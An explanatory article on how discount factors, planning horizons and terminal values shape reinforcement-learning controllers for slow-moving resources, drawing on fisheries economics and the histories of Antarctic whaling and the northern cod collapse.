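# Discount rates and planning horizons for AI agents that manage slow-moving natural resources

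## What does it mean for a controller to have a time preference?

An automated controller for a natural resource is a program that repeatedly decides how much to take now and how much to leave. It may set a fishing quota, a dose of fertiliser, the release from a dam or the hours at which a battery charges. Whatever it leaves can be worth something later, so the program needs a way to compare a benefit today with a benefit next year or in thirty years, and this is its time preference. A few numerical settings determine it, and a designer can easily fix it without meaning to.

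Fisheries are the clearest example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to set the yearly catch quota for a simulated fish population. The agent began with no knowledge of how the fish reproduce and learned by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error aimed at maximising a sum of rewards over time. Across 100 test runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the mathematically best policy, though it left slightly more fish in the water. The researchers then gave it stock estimates for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the hake declined steeply and catches fell only in proportion to the stock. The agent's quotas were far below the real catches for most of that period, and it would eventually have closed the fishery, but nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

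The agent may have been more patient than the people who managed the hake, but the quotas alone cannot show this, because a patient manager with an optimistic stock estimate may set the same quota as an impatient one with a good estimate. With a program, though, anyone can check the time preference in its settings.

### The decision loop

RL describes the yearly quota decision in four terms. The *state* is the situation when the decision is made, which here is the stock (the amount of fish at that time). The *action* is the quota. The *reward* is a number the controller receives after the action, such as the value of the catch. The *transition* is the rule, usually partly random, that turns this year's state and action into next year's state. For fish, it starts from the escapement, the stock left after the harvest, and adds a year of growth.

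The agent looks for a policy, a rule from states to actions, that makes the *discounted return* as large as possible on average:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each time step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and yearly steps, 100 tonnes of fish caught ten years later count as 35 tonnes. With γ = 0.99 they count as 90.

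### Discount factor, planning horizon, terminal value

A common shorthand converts γ into an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) time steps, which gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon can still affect the agent's choices. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its weight. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a formula for a stricter cut-off. For γ = 0.99, it puts the cut-off at about 460 steps, after which all later rewards combined are worth less than 1% of the largest possible total.

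A small difference in the discount factor γ can change an agent's decision. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore compare three routes. The first yields a reward of 2 per step after a delay of two steps, the second yields 10 per step after five, and the third yields 11 per step after six. If each step is a year, the choice resembles a manager's decision about how long to let a depleted fish stock recover. An agent that plans only five steps ahead chooses the first route, because the others yield nothing in that time. An agent with an infinite horizon and γ = 0.9 chooses the second, which has a discounted return of 59.0 against 58.5 for the third. The third route becomes better when γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, so a manager with γ = 0.92 would let the stock recover for a year longer than one with γ = 0.90.

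An agent with an average-reward objective maximises long-run reward per step without discounting, so it also takes the 11. But rewards from any finite initial period don't affect the long-run average, so a fishery that recovers in six years scores no better than one that recovers in sixty.

The planning horizon is the number of steps an agent looks ahead, or the length of the episodes it trains on, where an episode is one run of the simulator from start to reset. Safety researchers call an agent myopic if it gives no weight to anything past a brief fixed span. The horizon can count down to a last step, or the agent can look the same distance ahead at every step, which engineers call receding-horizon control. Suppose the horizon counts down from 20 years, and the reward is tonnes landed, with no cost of fishing. A fish left in the water at the end of year 20 earns no reward, so the best final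 quota is the entire stock. Setting γ to 1 does not help, because an agent that does not discount future rewards would still tend the stock for nineteen years and land all of it in the twentieth. Under receding-horizon control year 20 never arrives, but every plan still ends with landing the whole stock, and if the horizon is short enough, this affects the current year's quota.

A terminal value keeps a controller from treating whatever remains at the end of its planning horizon as worthless. It is the value that the designer or the learning algorithm assigns to the resource left at that point. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed its effect on simulated robots in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. A hopping robot whose inputs included the time remaining learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the time limit. This gained it some distance, and the run was about to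 end anyway. For tasks meant to continue past the time limit, the researchers added the estimated value of the last state, discounted for the delay, to the rewards earned before the limit. Trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps.

In code, whether a controller values what happens after an episode ends can depend on one flag. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a widely used interface between agents and simulators that separates *termination*, after which the value is zero, from *truncation*, where time ran out and the algorithm uses an estimate of the final state's value. If the end of a fishery episode is flagged as termination, the algorithm gives no value to fish still alive on the last day. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues built their simulated fishery on Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, which did not clearly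 separate termination from truncation.

If the agent's inputs leave out the time remaining, the same flag causes a different problem. Pardo and colleagues explain that, for such an agent, the time limit acts like a random chance that everything ends. If a stock stays level through 20-year episodes, for example, the ending comes in one year out of 20. This adds a 5% yearly risk to the designer's own discounting and lowers a gamma of 0.99 to about 0.94.

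### Why discount at all?

People put a gamma below 1 into a controller for three quite different reasons, and the symbol does not reveal which.

The discount factor γ can express a preference about time, which is how economists read it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the discount factor in economics as a basic feature of a decision-maker's preferences, a willingness to trade present for future consumption. Economists usually quote it as a discount rate δ (delta), the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less. With yearly steps, γ = 1/(1 + δ). Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, consider both impatience and changes in the unit used to measure rewards. Inflation or economic growth can make the same nominal reward count for less later, even for someone with no impatience. The rate a public body should use, called the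 social discount rate, is the subject of a separate, long-running dispute.

Another reason to discount is that the process may stop. If each step has a 1 − γ chance of being the last, an agent that adds up its undiscounted rewards until the end ranks policies exactly as an agent that discounts by γ does. Dewanto and Gallagher set out this equivalence, which requires that the chance of ending not depend on the state or the agent's actions. A change of government that closes the fishery for unrelated reasons might meet this condition. Stock collapse violates it, because heavy fishing makes collapse more likely. A designer who folds the risk of collapse into γ models it as something the agent can't affect, and the agent's best response is then to catch more now. The designer should instead put the risk in the transition rule, where a smaller quota can reduce it.

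Designers may also set gamma below 1 for convenience. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards from becoming infinite, and it makes standard solution methods converge. These methods revise their estimate of each state's value in repeated sweeps, and each sweep multiplies the worst-case error by gamma or less. This guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error within 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99. A lower gamma can also make learning less noisy, but it introduces some bias. Dewanto and Gallagher call this *artificial* discounting because it belongs to the solution method and not to the problem. It seems to be the usual case in RL. Tannira and Bettencourt write that the field treats gamma mostly as a setting chosen for computational convenience, and Rawat finds that researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter.

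An agent with γ = 0.95 because a ministry requires a discount rate of about 5% a year will aim for the same quotas as one with γ = 0.95 because training was faster at that value. The reason matters when someone asks whether the number is right. A γ that expresses a preference can be judged by ethical and economic arguments, and records of past closures help to check one that reflects the risk of closure. Neither kind of evidence supports a γ chosen for convenience, which should move towards 1 as algorithms improve. Such a choice may still do no harm. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the same policy is optimal for every γ above a critical value, so any γ in that range gives the right behaviour. However, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out, the critical value is hard to find.

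### Gamma needs a clock

A discount factor (gamma) applies per step, so its meaning depends on how long a step is. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) note that a gamma of 0.5 per second seems very impatient, but for a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds it is about 0.98 per step, which looks ordinary. The gamma for a step equals the yearly gamma raised to the power of the step's length in years. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies the same scaling "to prevent unfair shortsightedness". Without this scaling, a designer who makes a controller act more often also shortens its planning horizon.

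The value 0.99 is worth converting because users get it unless they change the setting. Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of RL algorithms, lists it as the default for TD3, the algorithm behind the fishery agent. *Twin-Delayed DDPG (TD3)*, a documentation page for the skrl library, lists the same default.

| Length of one step | Weight left on a reward one year away, at γ = 0.99 | Equivalent yearly discount rate | Effective horizon |
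|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 99% | about 1% | 100 years |
| Month | 89% | about 13% | 8.3 years |
| Week | 59% | about 69% | 1.9 years |
| Day | 2.6% | about 3,800% | 100 days |
| Hour | effectively zero | too large to be useful | about 4 days |

A quota agent that acts once a year with this default gives a catch thirty years away 74% of its full weight. A reservoir controller that acts once a day with the same default gives water a year away only 2.6%. That is equivalent to an annual discount rate of about 3,800%, which people who leave the default in a daily controller probably don't intend.

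To discount at 3.5% a year, a designer needs a gamma of 0.966 with yearly steps, 0.9971 with monthly steps and about 0.99991 with daily steps. Each of these has an effective horizon of 29 or 30 years. Rounding the daily figure to 0.9999 gives a harmless 3.7% a year, but using 0.999 gives 44%. Designers still have a strong incentive to use a smaller gamma, because the hundredfold cut in error that took about 460 sweeps at 0.99 takes about 51,000 at 0.99991.

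### What makes a resource slow

How much damage a wrong gamma does depends on the resource. Tannira and Bettencourt write the change in a stock as its growth minus what the agent takes, and a resource is slow when its growth or refill rate is small compared with the rate at which someone can take it, regardless of the number of years involved. A fish population that grows by 10% a year is slow if a fleet can land 60% of it in one season. So is a reservoir that the gates can empty in two months and that three wet winters barely refill. A battery's charge is not slow, because it goes back in about as fast as it comes out, but the battery's capacity to hold charge is, because use wears it away and nothing restores it.

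In that imaginary fishery, the fleet can halve the stock within a season, and the stock then takes a little over seven years to recover with no fishing at all. At γ = 0.99 with yearly steps, the recovery falls well within the effective horizon, so the catches lost during it count almost in full. With monthly steps, the recovery ends close to the horizon. With daily steps, the big catch from halving the stock counts in full, but a tonne lost in the seventh year counts for less than a billionth of a tonne. Whether halving the stock could still be the best policy depends on how the growth rate compares with the discount rate.

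## When does discounting make it optimal to use up a renewable resource?

An owner who leaves a fish in the water is making an investment. The fish will grow and breed, but the money from selling it would have earned interest. The economist Anthony Scott described conservation as an investment in 1954, as Munro and Sumaila (2015) recount in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, yet the standard model of a fishery left out time for the next twenty years. When economists added time, they derived a simple rule for how many fish to leave, and under that rule an owner with perfect information and full control will sometimes leave none.

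### The marginal-growth rule

Let s be the escapement in tonnes and F(s) the growth it produces by the next season. Suppose a tonne sells for 1 and costs nothing to catch. An owner who leaves one more tonne gives up 1 now. Next season the water holds 1 + F′(s) extra tonnes, where F′(s) is the marginal growth, the additional growth that comes from that one tonne. The owner can land all of the extra fish and still leave the same escapement as before, so they are worth γ(1 + F′(s)) today. Leaving the tonne pays if this is more than 1. Marginal growth falls as the stock gets crowded, so the owner should go on leaving fish up to the point where

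γ(1 + F′(s)) = 1, which is the same as F′(s) = δ.

To get numbers out of this, economists usually assume logistic growth:

F(s) = r s (1 − s/K)

Here K is the stock at which growth stops because the habitat is full, and r is the yearly growth rate of a stock too small to be crowded. Marginal growth is then r(1 − 2s/K), and setting it equal to δ gives the best escapement:

s = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

An owner who doesn't discount leaves half of K. Growth is greatest there, and fisheries scientists call the catch it supports the maximum sustainable yield. Any positive discount rate puts the target lower, and once δ reaches r the target is zero. For K = 100 tonnes, the results for a slow and a fast stock are:

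| Yearly discount rate | Slow stock (r = 0.05): escapement | Slow stock: yearly catch | Fast stock (r = 0.5): escapement | Fast stock: yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1.25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 1.2 | 49 | 12.5 |
| 3% | 20 | 0.8 | 47 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 45 | 12.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 12.0 |

Each extra percentage point on the discount rate lowers the target by ten tonnes for the slow stock and by one tonne for the fast stock.

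At a high enough interest rate, an owner earns more by selling the whole stock than by keeping some of it for a perpetual catch. Suppose the slow stock starts at 100 tonnes. At 5% interest, an owner who sells all of it receives 5 a year in interest, while one who sells 50 tonnes and keeps 50 receives 2.5 in interest and 1.25 in fish, a total of 3.75. At 3%, selling everything brings in 3 a year, while selling 80 tonnes and keeping 20 brings in 2.4 in interest and 0.8 in fish, a total of 3.2.

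The owner liquidates the stock when the discount factor γ is low enough that γ(1 + r) is 1 or less. For the slow stock, that means a γ of about 0.952 or less. A quota agent that acts once a year and solves this problem correctly would therefore keep about 40 tonnes of the slow stock with γ = 0.99 and none with γ = 0.95. If the designer keeps γ at 0.99 but shortens the step to a month, the yearly discount rate rises enough that the agent liquidates the slow stock. With weekly steps, it liquidates the fast stock too.

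The rule gives a target, and the fastest way to reach it is also the best as long as the reward is proportional to the catch. In *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979) describe an owner who fishes at full capacity when the stock is above the target and closes the fishery when it is below. They call the closure drastic, which it is for slow stocks. An owner who discounts at 1% and takes over the slow stock with 5 tonnes left should not fish for about fifty years.

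Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, found that the best policy can keep the same form when growth varies randomly from year to year, as it does in reality. The manager picks one escapement, harvests down to that level in good years and doesn't harvest in bad ones. If harvesting costs nothing and a bad year never leaves the stock below that level, the best escapement is also the same as it would be without the randomness, because only average growth matters to an owner who maximises average returns. The result depends on the manager knowing the stock before each harvest, and it can fail when stock estimates have large errors.

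### Clark's argument that an owner may choose extinction

Economists of the 1950s and 1960s mostly blamed overfishing on open access. When anyone may fish, nobody gains by leaving a fish that somebody else will take, so having a single owner seems to solve the problem. In 1962 James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a sole owner would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate.

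According to Munro and Sumaila, the mathematician Colin Clark disagreed, arguing in 1971 that a rational sole owner with any positive discount rate could go below that level, and two further articles in 1973 described conditions under which the owner would fish the stock to extinction. The articles attracted attention, but many economists regarded the result as a curiosity with little bearing on real fisheries. Scott had already noticed in 1955 that an owner who cares only about the current season will run a fishery down as far as open access does.

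Clark's own condition for extinction is stricter than δ > r. It requires the discount rate to exceed 2r and the last fish to sell for more than it costs to catch. The factor of two accounts for harvest costs. When fish are harder to find in a smaller stock, leaving some in the water lowers next year's harvest costs as well as letting the stock grow. If the last fish is still profitable to catch and costs rise ever more steeply as the stock shrinks, this saving adds at most r to the return from growth, so no fish are worth leaving at a discount rate above 2r. Clark's example was the blue whale, and Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* puts its maximum reproductive potential at about 10% a year. An owner would then need a discount rate above 20% for this condition to make extinction certain, compared with 10% under the simple rule that ignores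 harvest costs.

A public manager who maximised profit at the same discount rate as the private owner would reach the same conclusion. Munro and Sumaila give two reasons to expect a different choice. Society's discount rate is probably lower than a private firm's, and the public may value the existence of the species, which a private owner has little reason to count. If each tonne in the water is worth e a year to the public, the condition becomes F′(s) + e = δ, so existence value has the same effect as lowering the discount rate by e. For the slow stock at a 5% discount rate, an existence value of 0.02 a year on a tonne that sells for 1 raises the target stock from zero to 20 tonnes.

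### Fish that cost more to catch as they get scarce

Harvest costs are the main reason to doubt that Clark's result applies widely. Let c(x) be the cost of catching a tonne when the stock is x. The owner now compares profits on a tonne instead of prices, and the rule becomes

γ(1 + F′(s)) × (1 − c(s + F(s))) = 1 − c(s)

The right-hand side is the profit on the last tonne taken this season. The left-hand side is the discounted profit next season from leaving it. Suppose c(x) = 20/x, so that fishing breaks even at a stock of 20 tonnes. At a 5% discount rate, the owner of the slow stock now leaves 37 tonnes, compared with none when harvesting was free. At 10% the owner leaves 29, and no discount rate makes it profitable to fish the stock below 20. If fishing breaks even at 40 tonnes, the owner discounting at 5% leaves 56, which is more than the 50 that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

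Sinn (1982) made the general argument in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, a reply to a model by the economist Vernon Smith in which an optimal plan drives a species to extinction if it grows slowly enough. Sinn traced this result to an assumption Smith had carried over from factories, that doubling both the workforce and the fish stock exactly doubles the catch. Doubling everything in a factory should double its output, but the ocean stays the same size. If the fish are twice as dense, each fisherman should catch more, so twice as many fishermen should more than double the total. Sinn therefore assumed that the catch per fisherman depends only on the density of fish and falls to zero as they disappear. The cost of catching a fish then rises without limit, so the owner always keeps some stock, however slowly it grows.

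Sinn notes that this protection would fail for some fish that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, for which a day's fishing may stay productive down to the last catch. If the cost of catching a fish stays below its price until the stock is gone, Clark's argument applies again. A rise in the price of a rare fish would also weaken the protection by lowering the stock at which fishing breaks even.

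The discount rate also affects harvest costs, because boats are investments. Clark, Clarke and Munro calculate the yearly cost of a boat as its price multiplied by the sum of the discount rate and the rate of wear. A higher discount rate therefore gives an owner less reason to leave fish in the water, but it also makes boats more expensive, which discourages fishing. Once the owner has bought boats that can't be resold, only running costs matter, so the best policy is to fish the stock down further than if the boats could be resold.

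The dispute over Clark's result reopened in December 2007, when Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn published a study in *Science* of bigeye and yellowfin tuna in the western and central Pacific, and northern tiger prawn and orange roughy in Australia. They found that profits were highest when stocks were above the level of maximum sustainable yield. Mongabay's *Conservation promotes larger fish stocks and higher profits for fishermen* (2007) reports their explanation that boats spend less on fuel and other costs when fish are plentiful. Hilborn added the condition that fishers must hold long-term harvesting rights, so that those who cut their catch now get the later gains. Munro and Sumaila report that the three researchers also dismissed the threat of extinction, even at high discount rates.

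Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) objected in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that the old fear of extinction under private ownership was "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment with the same main title, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied that extinction can't be presumed optimal. They showed that the most profitable stock may exceed the stock that gives maximum sustainable yield, even when growth is very slow and the discount rate is much higher. In the example above with a break-even stock of 40 tonnes, the target stays above that level, 50 tonnes, until the discount rate is almost twice r.

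These positions are compatible, and what separates them is how the catch depends on effort and stock. Economists often write the catch as

h = q E^α x^β

where E is fishing effort, x is the stock and q is a constant. Suppose an owner takes the same share of the stock every year as it shrinks. The effort needed per fish is then proportional to x raised to the power (1 − α − β)/α. If α + β is greater than 1, effort per fish grows without limit as the stock disappears, and Clark proved that extinction is never optimal in this case, whatever the discount rate. If α + β equals 1, the last fish takes no more effort than the first. Clark showed that for sums of 1 or less, some combination of price, cost and discount rate makes extinction optimal.

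Grafton's group had estimated α + β = 1 for the fishery at the centre of their reply, a property Sinn had found implausible in Smith's model. The estimate supports Clark's position, because it means that harvest costs can't rule out extinction at every discount rate. This account comes from Munro and Sumaila, Clark's co-authors in the exchange, but the algebra doesn't depend on who reports it. The result doesn't make extinction the best plan at that fishery's actual prices and costs.

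*Maximizing profits and conserving stocks in the Australian Northern Prawn Fishery* (Kompas, Dichmont and colleagues, 2010) describes that fishery as one of the few to have adopted the most profitable stock, based on discounted profit, as its target.

### The starting stock

So far we have assumed that each tonne sells for the same price, however large the catch. But in a small market, a big catch lowers the price. In *The optimal extinction of a renewable natural resource*, Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979) studied benefits that are not proportional to the catch. They found that when the interest rate exceeds the growth potential of the species, extinction is still optimal, but only if the initial stock is small. If the initial stock is large enough, extinction need not be optimal even at an infinite interest rate.

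An owner with an infinite discount rate cares only about this year's profit, but may still leave enough stock to sustain the catch. Suppose the owner of the fast stock earns the most by landing 10 tonnes a year, because a larger catch would lower the price too much. If the first season opens with more than about 38 tonnes, growth can support this catch indefinitely, and the stock left after each harvest settles at about 72 tonnes. If it opens with less, the catch exceeds growth every year until the stock is gone.

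The form of the reward therefore matters as much as the discount factor γ. If the reward is tonnes landed, it leaves out the fall in price as the catch grows and the rise in fuel costs as fish become scarce, both of which would limit fishing. The optimal stock is then set by F′(s) = δ alone, and slow-growing stocks are depleted most.

Even a low discount rate can fail to save a species that needs a minimum number of animals to survive. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) proved that if some fishing is profitable below this minimum viable stock, then extinction is optimal from any starting stock close enough above it, whatever the discount rate. The proof uses the fact that a stock just above the minimum recovers slowly, because its growth is at most proportional to its surplus over the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 10 tonnes and the surplus grows by at most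 5% a year. A stock of 10.1 tonnes then needs more than 90 years to reach 20, and a stock of 10.01 needs about 140. The closer the stock starts to the minimum, the less the recovered fishery is worth today, until the owner earns more by selling the remaining fish.

This holds even if the cost of catching a fish becomes infinite as the stock approaches zero, because the species is lost well before the stock reaches zero. Sinn had already pointed out this limit to the protection that harvest costs provide. High fixed costs can still protect the species by making fishing unprofitable before the stock reaches the minimum. Cropper notes that open-access fishing may have brought a stock close to its minimum. A new sole owner, or a controller that starts work on a depleted stock, may therefore profit most by fishing it to extinction, even at a discount rate that would have led it to conserve a healthy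 stock.

Olson and Roy combined these complications in a yearly-step model in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Non-Concave Production*. The returns depend on the stock as well as the catch, and growth speeds up with size at first, then slows. They proved that conservation can be optimal even with a discount rate above the stock's growth rate at every size, as long as a larger stock raises returns strongly enough. They then solved one numerical example at three discount rates:

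- At 10%, the owner closes the fishery while stocks are low, and the species survives from any starting point.
- At 45%, there is a critical stock. The owner conserves from above it and harvests everything from below it.
- At 47%, the owner conserves only from a middle range of stocks, and extinction is optimal from both low and high ones.

Surprisingly, extinction can be optimal even when the stock starts high. In this example, a larger stock lowers the value of leaving an extra fish, so an owner who starts with many fish leaves few. At a discount rate of 47%, the owner leaves so few that next year's stock falls in the range where taking everything is best, so the owner might as well take everything now. A change of two percentage points in the discount rate was enough to make a large stock unsafe. The discount rates are extreme and the species is imaginary, but a designer who tests a controller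 only from a typical starting stock could miss this kind of change.

### A fixed end date

A fixed end date leads to liquidation even without discounting, and the marginal-growth rule gives the catches before then. Consider a 20-year plan for the fast stock at 5%, with no harvest costs. In each of the first 19 years, a tonne left in the water is still worth γ(1 + F′(s)), because the owner can sell the extra fish the following season. The target therefore stays at 45 tonnes and the owner lands about 12 tonnes a year, exactly as in a plan without end. In year 20 the owner lands all 57 tonnes, which can't be predicted from the earlier catches. The right terminal value is easy to find in this simple case. If the plan values the fish alive at the start of year 21 at their market price, discounted by one year, the target in year 20 is also 45 tonnes.

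In *Playing games against nature*, Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012) found the same effect in a model fitted to 33 years of records (1975 to 2007) for Pacific halibut in one area of the Gulf of Alaska. Using a discount rate of 5%, they computed the 33-year policy with the highest profit under the worst growth conditions that the data allowed. Each year the fishery opens, it costs $5 million regardless of the catch, so the best policy alternates closures with large harvests. In the first year, for instance, the fleet should fish only if the stock exceeds about 177 million pounds, and should then reduce it to 133 million.

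The policy sets a much larger harvest in the last year, which the researchers call an artifact of the finite horizon. Even that harvest would leave some halibut, because with the fitted harvest costs, fishing becomes unprofitable once the stock falls to about 70 million pounds.

The artifact is easy to overlook because the final harvest supplies less than 8% of the policy's discounted revenue. That share is small partly because a dollar earned in year 33 counts for only 20 cents at this discount rate. A designer who cut the rate to protect the halibut but kept the end date would make the final harvest a larger part of the plan's value.

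Ermon and colleagues also tried a rolling (or receding) horizon, making a new 33-year plan every year. The closures remained, but the final sell-off disappeared. Over the same 33 years, the rolling horizon earned $874 million in discounted revenue, compared with $905 million for the fixed plan and $707 million for the harvest rates that managers had actually used. The $874 million excludes the value of the halibut still in the water at the end.

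## Why has long-term management of fish, forests and water failed in the past?

An impatient owner can benefit from deliberately depleting a slow-moving resource. A patient manager can also deplete it unintentionally if the stock estimate is wrong, rivals take whatever the manager leaves, the plan stops at a fixed date, or the manager has no power to enforce a limit. Raising the discount factor makes a manager more patient but doesn't fix these other problems.

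To tell these causes apart, we need to know what the managers believed and what they could control. If they thought they were conserving the stock, their model was probably at fault. If they knew better and wanted to stop but couldn't, the likelier causes are rivals and weak authority. Discounting is the best explanation when people knew, had control and went on anyway. Most real cases are mixtures:

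| Case | Main causes | Part played by discounting or a short horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic whaling, 1930s to 1970s | Rival fleets, and a commission that could not bind them | Probably large, but hard to separate from rivalry |
| Northern cod, 1977 to 1992 | Stock estimates that were far too high | Small at first, then a delay in cutting quotas |
| High Plains aquifer | Rival users, and planned depletion in some places | Some rules looked only 25 or 50 years ahead |
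| Colorado River reservoirs | Overestimated river flow, weak authority to cut use | Little sign of it |
| German forests | Wrong assumptions about replanted conifers | Disputed, since interest favours early felling |

### Antarctic whaling

Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including some 2.05 million in the Southern Hemisphere, according to an estimate reported by Scientific American. *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling* (Clark and Lamberson, 1982) traces the industry's expansion to the 1926 season, when Norwegian whalers introduced factory ships that could process whales at sea. In the 1930/31 season, 41 factory ships and 200 catcher boats took more than 40,000 whales in the Antarctic, and the price of whale oil fell sharply.

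Whaling companies agreed on the first catch limits in 1932, mainly to get the price of whale oil back up. Holt, one of three scientists whom the International Whaling Commission asked for independent advice in the 1960s, gives a detailed account of what followed in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*. The companies counted their catch in "blue whale units", based on oil yield. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales.

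The blue whale unit did great damage because whalers could fill a quota with any mix of species. A species usually gets some protection as it becomes scarce, because it becomes more expensive to catch. But under the pooled quota, revenue from fin whales covered the cost of the voyage, and a crew that came across one of the last blue whales could shoot it at almost no extra cost.

In 1944 governments set a whaling limit of 16,000 units for the first season after the war. Three scientists had come up with the number without knowing the size of any stock, and one admitted that if it was too high, whaling would soon be finished. So a wrong model helped start the post-war decline, but by 1963 ignorance was no longer much of an excuse. Holt and his colleagues advised the commission to protect blue and humpback whales completely, and estimated the sustainable catch of fin whales at about 5,000 a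 year, or 2,500 units. The commission had promised in 1960 to bring its limit into line with the science by July 1964, but it set a limit of 10,000 units for the next season.

The vote shows how little power the commission had. Any government that objected to a limit within a set period was exempt from it. Holt reports that many commissioners who wanted 4,000 units voted for 10,000, because they expected at least three whaling countries to object to anything lower, which would have brought back the old limit of 15,000. The founding convention also prohibited the commission from dividing the catch among countries, so they had to do this outside it. When the talks on shares failed in 1959, Norway and the Netherlands left the commission, and the Netherlands stayed out until 1962. In 1964 the members couldn't agree on any limit. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, asked to take over the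 scientific work, warned that it would not help with "the more efficient destruction of the resource".

Would a single owner have behaved better? The 1963 advice allows a rough check. The scientists estimated that if whaling stopped after the coming season, the fin whale stock could support a catch of 20,000 a year after about 11 years. If catches stayed above 5,000 a year, the stock would be close to extinction within 10 to 20 years. Compare two plans:

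- Catch nothing for 11 years, then 20,000 fin whales a year for ever.
- Catch 20,000 a year for ten years, then nothing.

If every whale earns the same profit, waiting is the better plan only at discount rates below about 7%. This comparison is biased toward the ten-year plan, because the whole Antarctic fleet took only 8,429 units of all species in 1963/64, equivalent to about 17,000 fin whales. But Holt says the scientists' advice later proved far too optimistic about the stocks, which makes waiting look worse. A company that expected a 10% return could reasonably have decided to use up the fin whales.

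Holt uses Colin Clark's argument for liquidating slow-growing stocks to explain roughly what happened in whaling. He concludes that the negotiations were really about winding down the industry in an orderly way. Clark's later work added that gradual depletion is the most profitable, because faster depletion would require extra ships that would be needed for only part of their working lives of twenty years or more. Some of the whaling profits went into Norwegian shipbuilding. In 1942 the chairman of the largest British whaling company urged his government to allow as much whale oil production as possible in the first season or two after the war, and to leave conservation until later.

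Discounting could explain these facts, but competition could explain them about as well. A company that expects others to kill the whales it spares will also want its whale oil early, whatever its discount rate. Antarctic whaling never had a sole owner, so we can't measure how much each cause contributed.

Better limits might not have been enough either. Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014), in *Emptying the oceans*, put the Soviet Union's worldwide catch at 534,204 whales, of which it failed to report 178,811. The whaling countries had agreed in 1963 to put observers on each other's factory ships, but the ships were still sailing without them several seasons later. Clark and Lamberson give a somewhat more favorable account of the commission, in which conservation had limited but growing success until a new policy in 1975. By 1980 the killing of most baleen species was prohibited, but the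 large species were already severely depleted.

### Northern cod

Foreign trawlers drove the catch of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador up to 800,000 tons in 1968, about three times the historical average, and the stock collapsed. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles. Its fisheries department adopted a cautious plan to limit the catch to about 20% of the fishable stock each year, so that the number of spawning fish could grow. Quotas rose from 135,000 tons in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, and most people believed the plan was working.

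*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) reports the findings of a panel that the fisheries minister appointed after the department's scientists revised their figures. The panel found that fleets had been fishing at no less than double the intended rate since 1977. It put fishing mortality at the time of the review at 0.45 or higher, which means that fishing removed more than a third of the available fish in a year. The stock had still grown until 1984 because of several good years for young fish, and this growth hid the overfishing.

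The error came largely from how the department estimated the stock. Its two main indicators were the catches of research vessels that surveyed the area every autumn and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Trawlers go where the fish are densest, and their equipment improves, so their catch rates can stay high while the stock shrinks. By 1986, trawler catch rates had risen from their 1983 level, but the survey showed a decline.

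Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich report in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that George Winters, a senior scientist there, then argued in a paper that the department had overestimated the stock since 1977 by relying too heavily on data from the trawlers. He complained that the assessors had settled on an arbitrary point between the two indicators, when one of them might be wrong. Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland also concluded that the stock was smaller than the official estimate. The department's advisory committee accepted that past estimates had been too high and that fishing had been about twice as heavy as intended. But it called the uncertainty "not unusual" for a cod stock and repeated its forecast of growth.

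No discount rate would have corrected the overestimate of the fish stock, even one that gave the year 2100 as much weight as next year. If the estimate is twice the true stock, a catch set at 20% of the estimate removes 40% of the fish.

This excuse no longer holds after 1988. Early in 1989 the department's scientists advised that meeting the original target would require halving the quota. The minister cut it from 266,000 tons to 235,000 and commissioned the review. For 1991 the advisory committee calculated that the target allowed 100,000 tons, but said the quota did not need to go that low yet. The government and industry representatives who discussed the quota then considered only options of 150,000 tons or more, and the minister chose 190,000. The fishery closed in 1992. Hutchings and colleagues estimated that spawning fish had declined nearly 100-fold.

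There was some short-sightedness at the end, although no plan expressed it as a discount rate. Even Harris's panel, which wanted to reduce fishing mortality to 0.2, suggested stopping at 0.3 first because an immediate cut to 0.2 would cause drastic social and economic harm. It is hard to say whether a faster cut in 1989 would have saved the fishery.

Overfishing by other countries made matters worse. In 1986 the international body responsible for the waters just outside the Canadian zone proposed a quota of about 36,000 tons for European Community countries, which then reported catching about 100,000. The overrun was serious, but Canada controlled most of the fishery and was unknowingly exceeding its own target.

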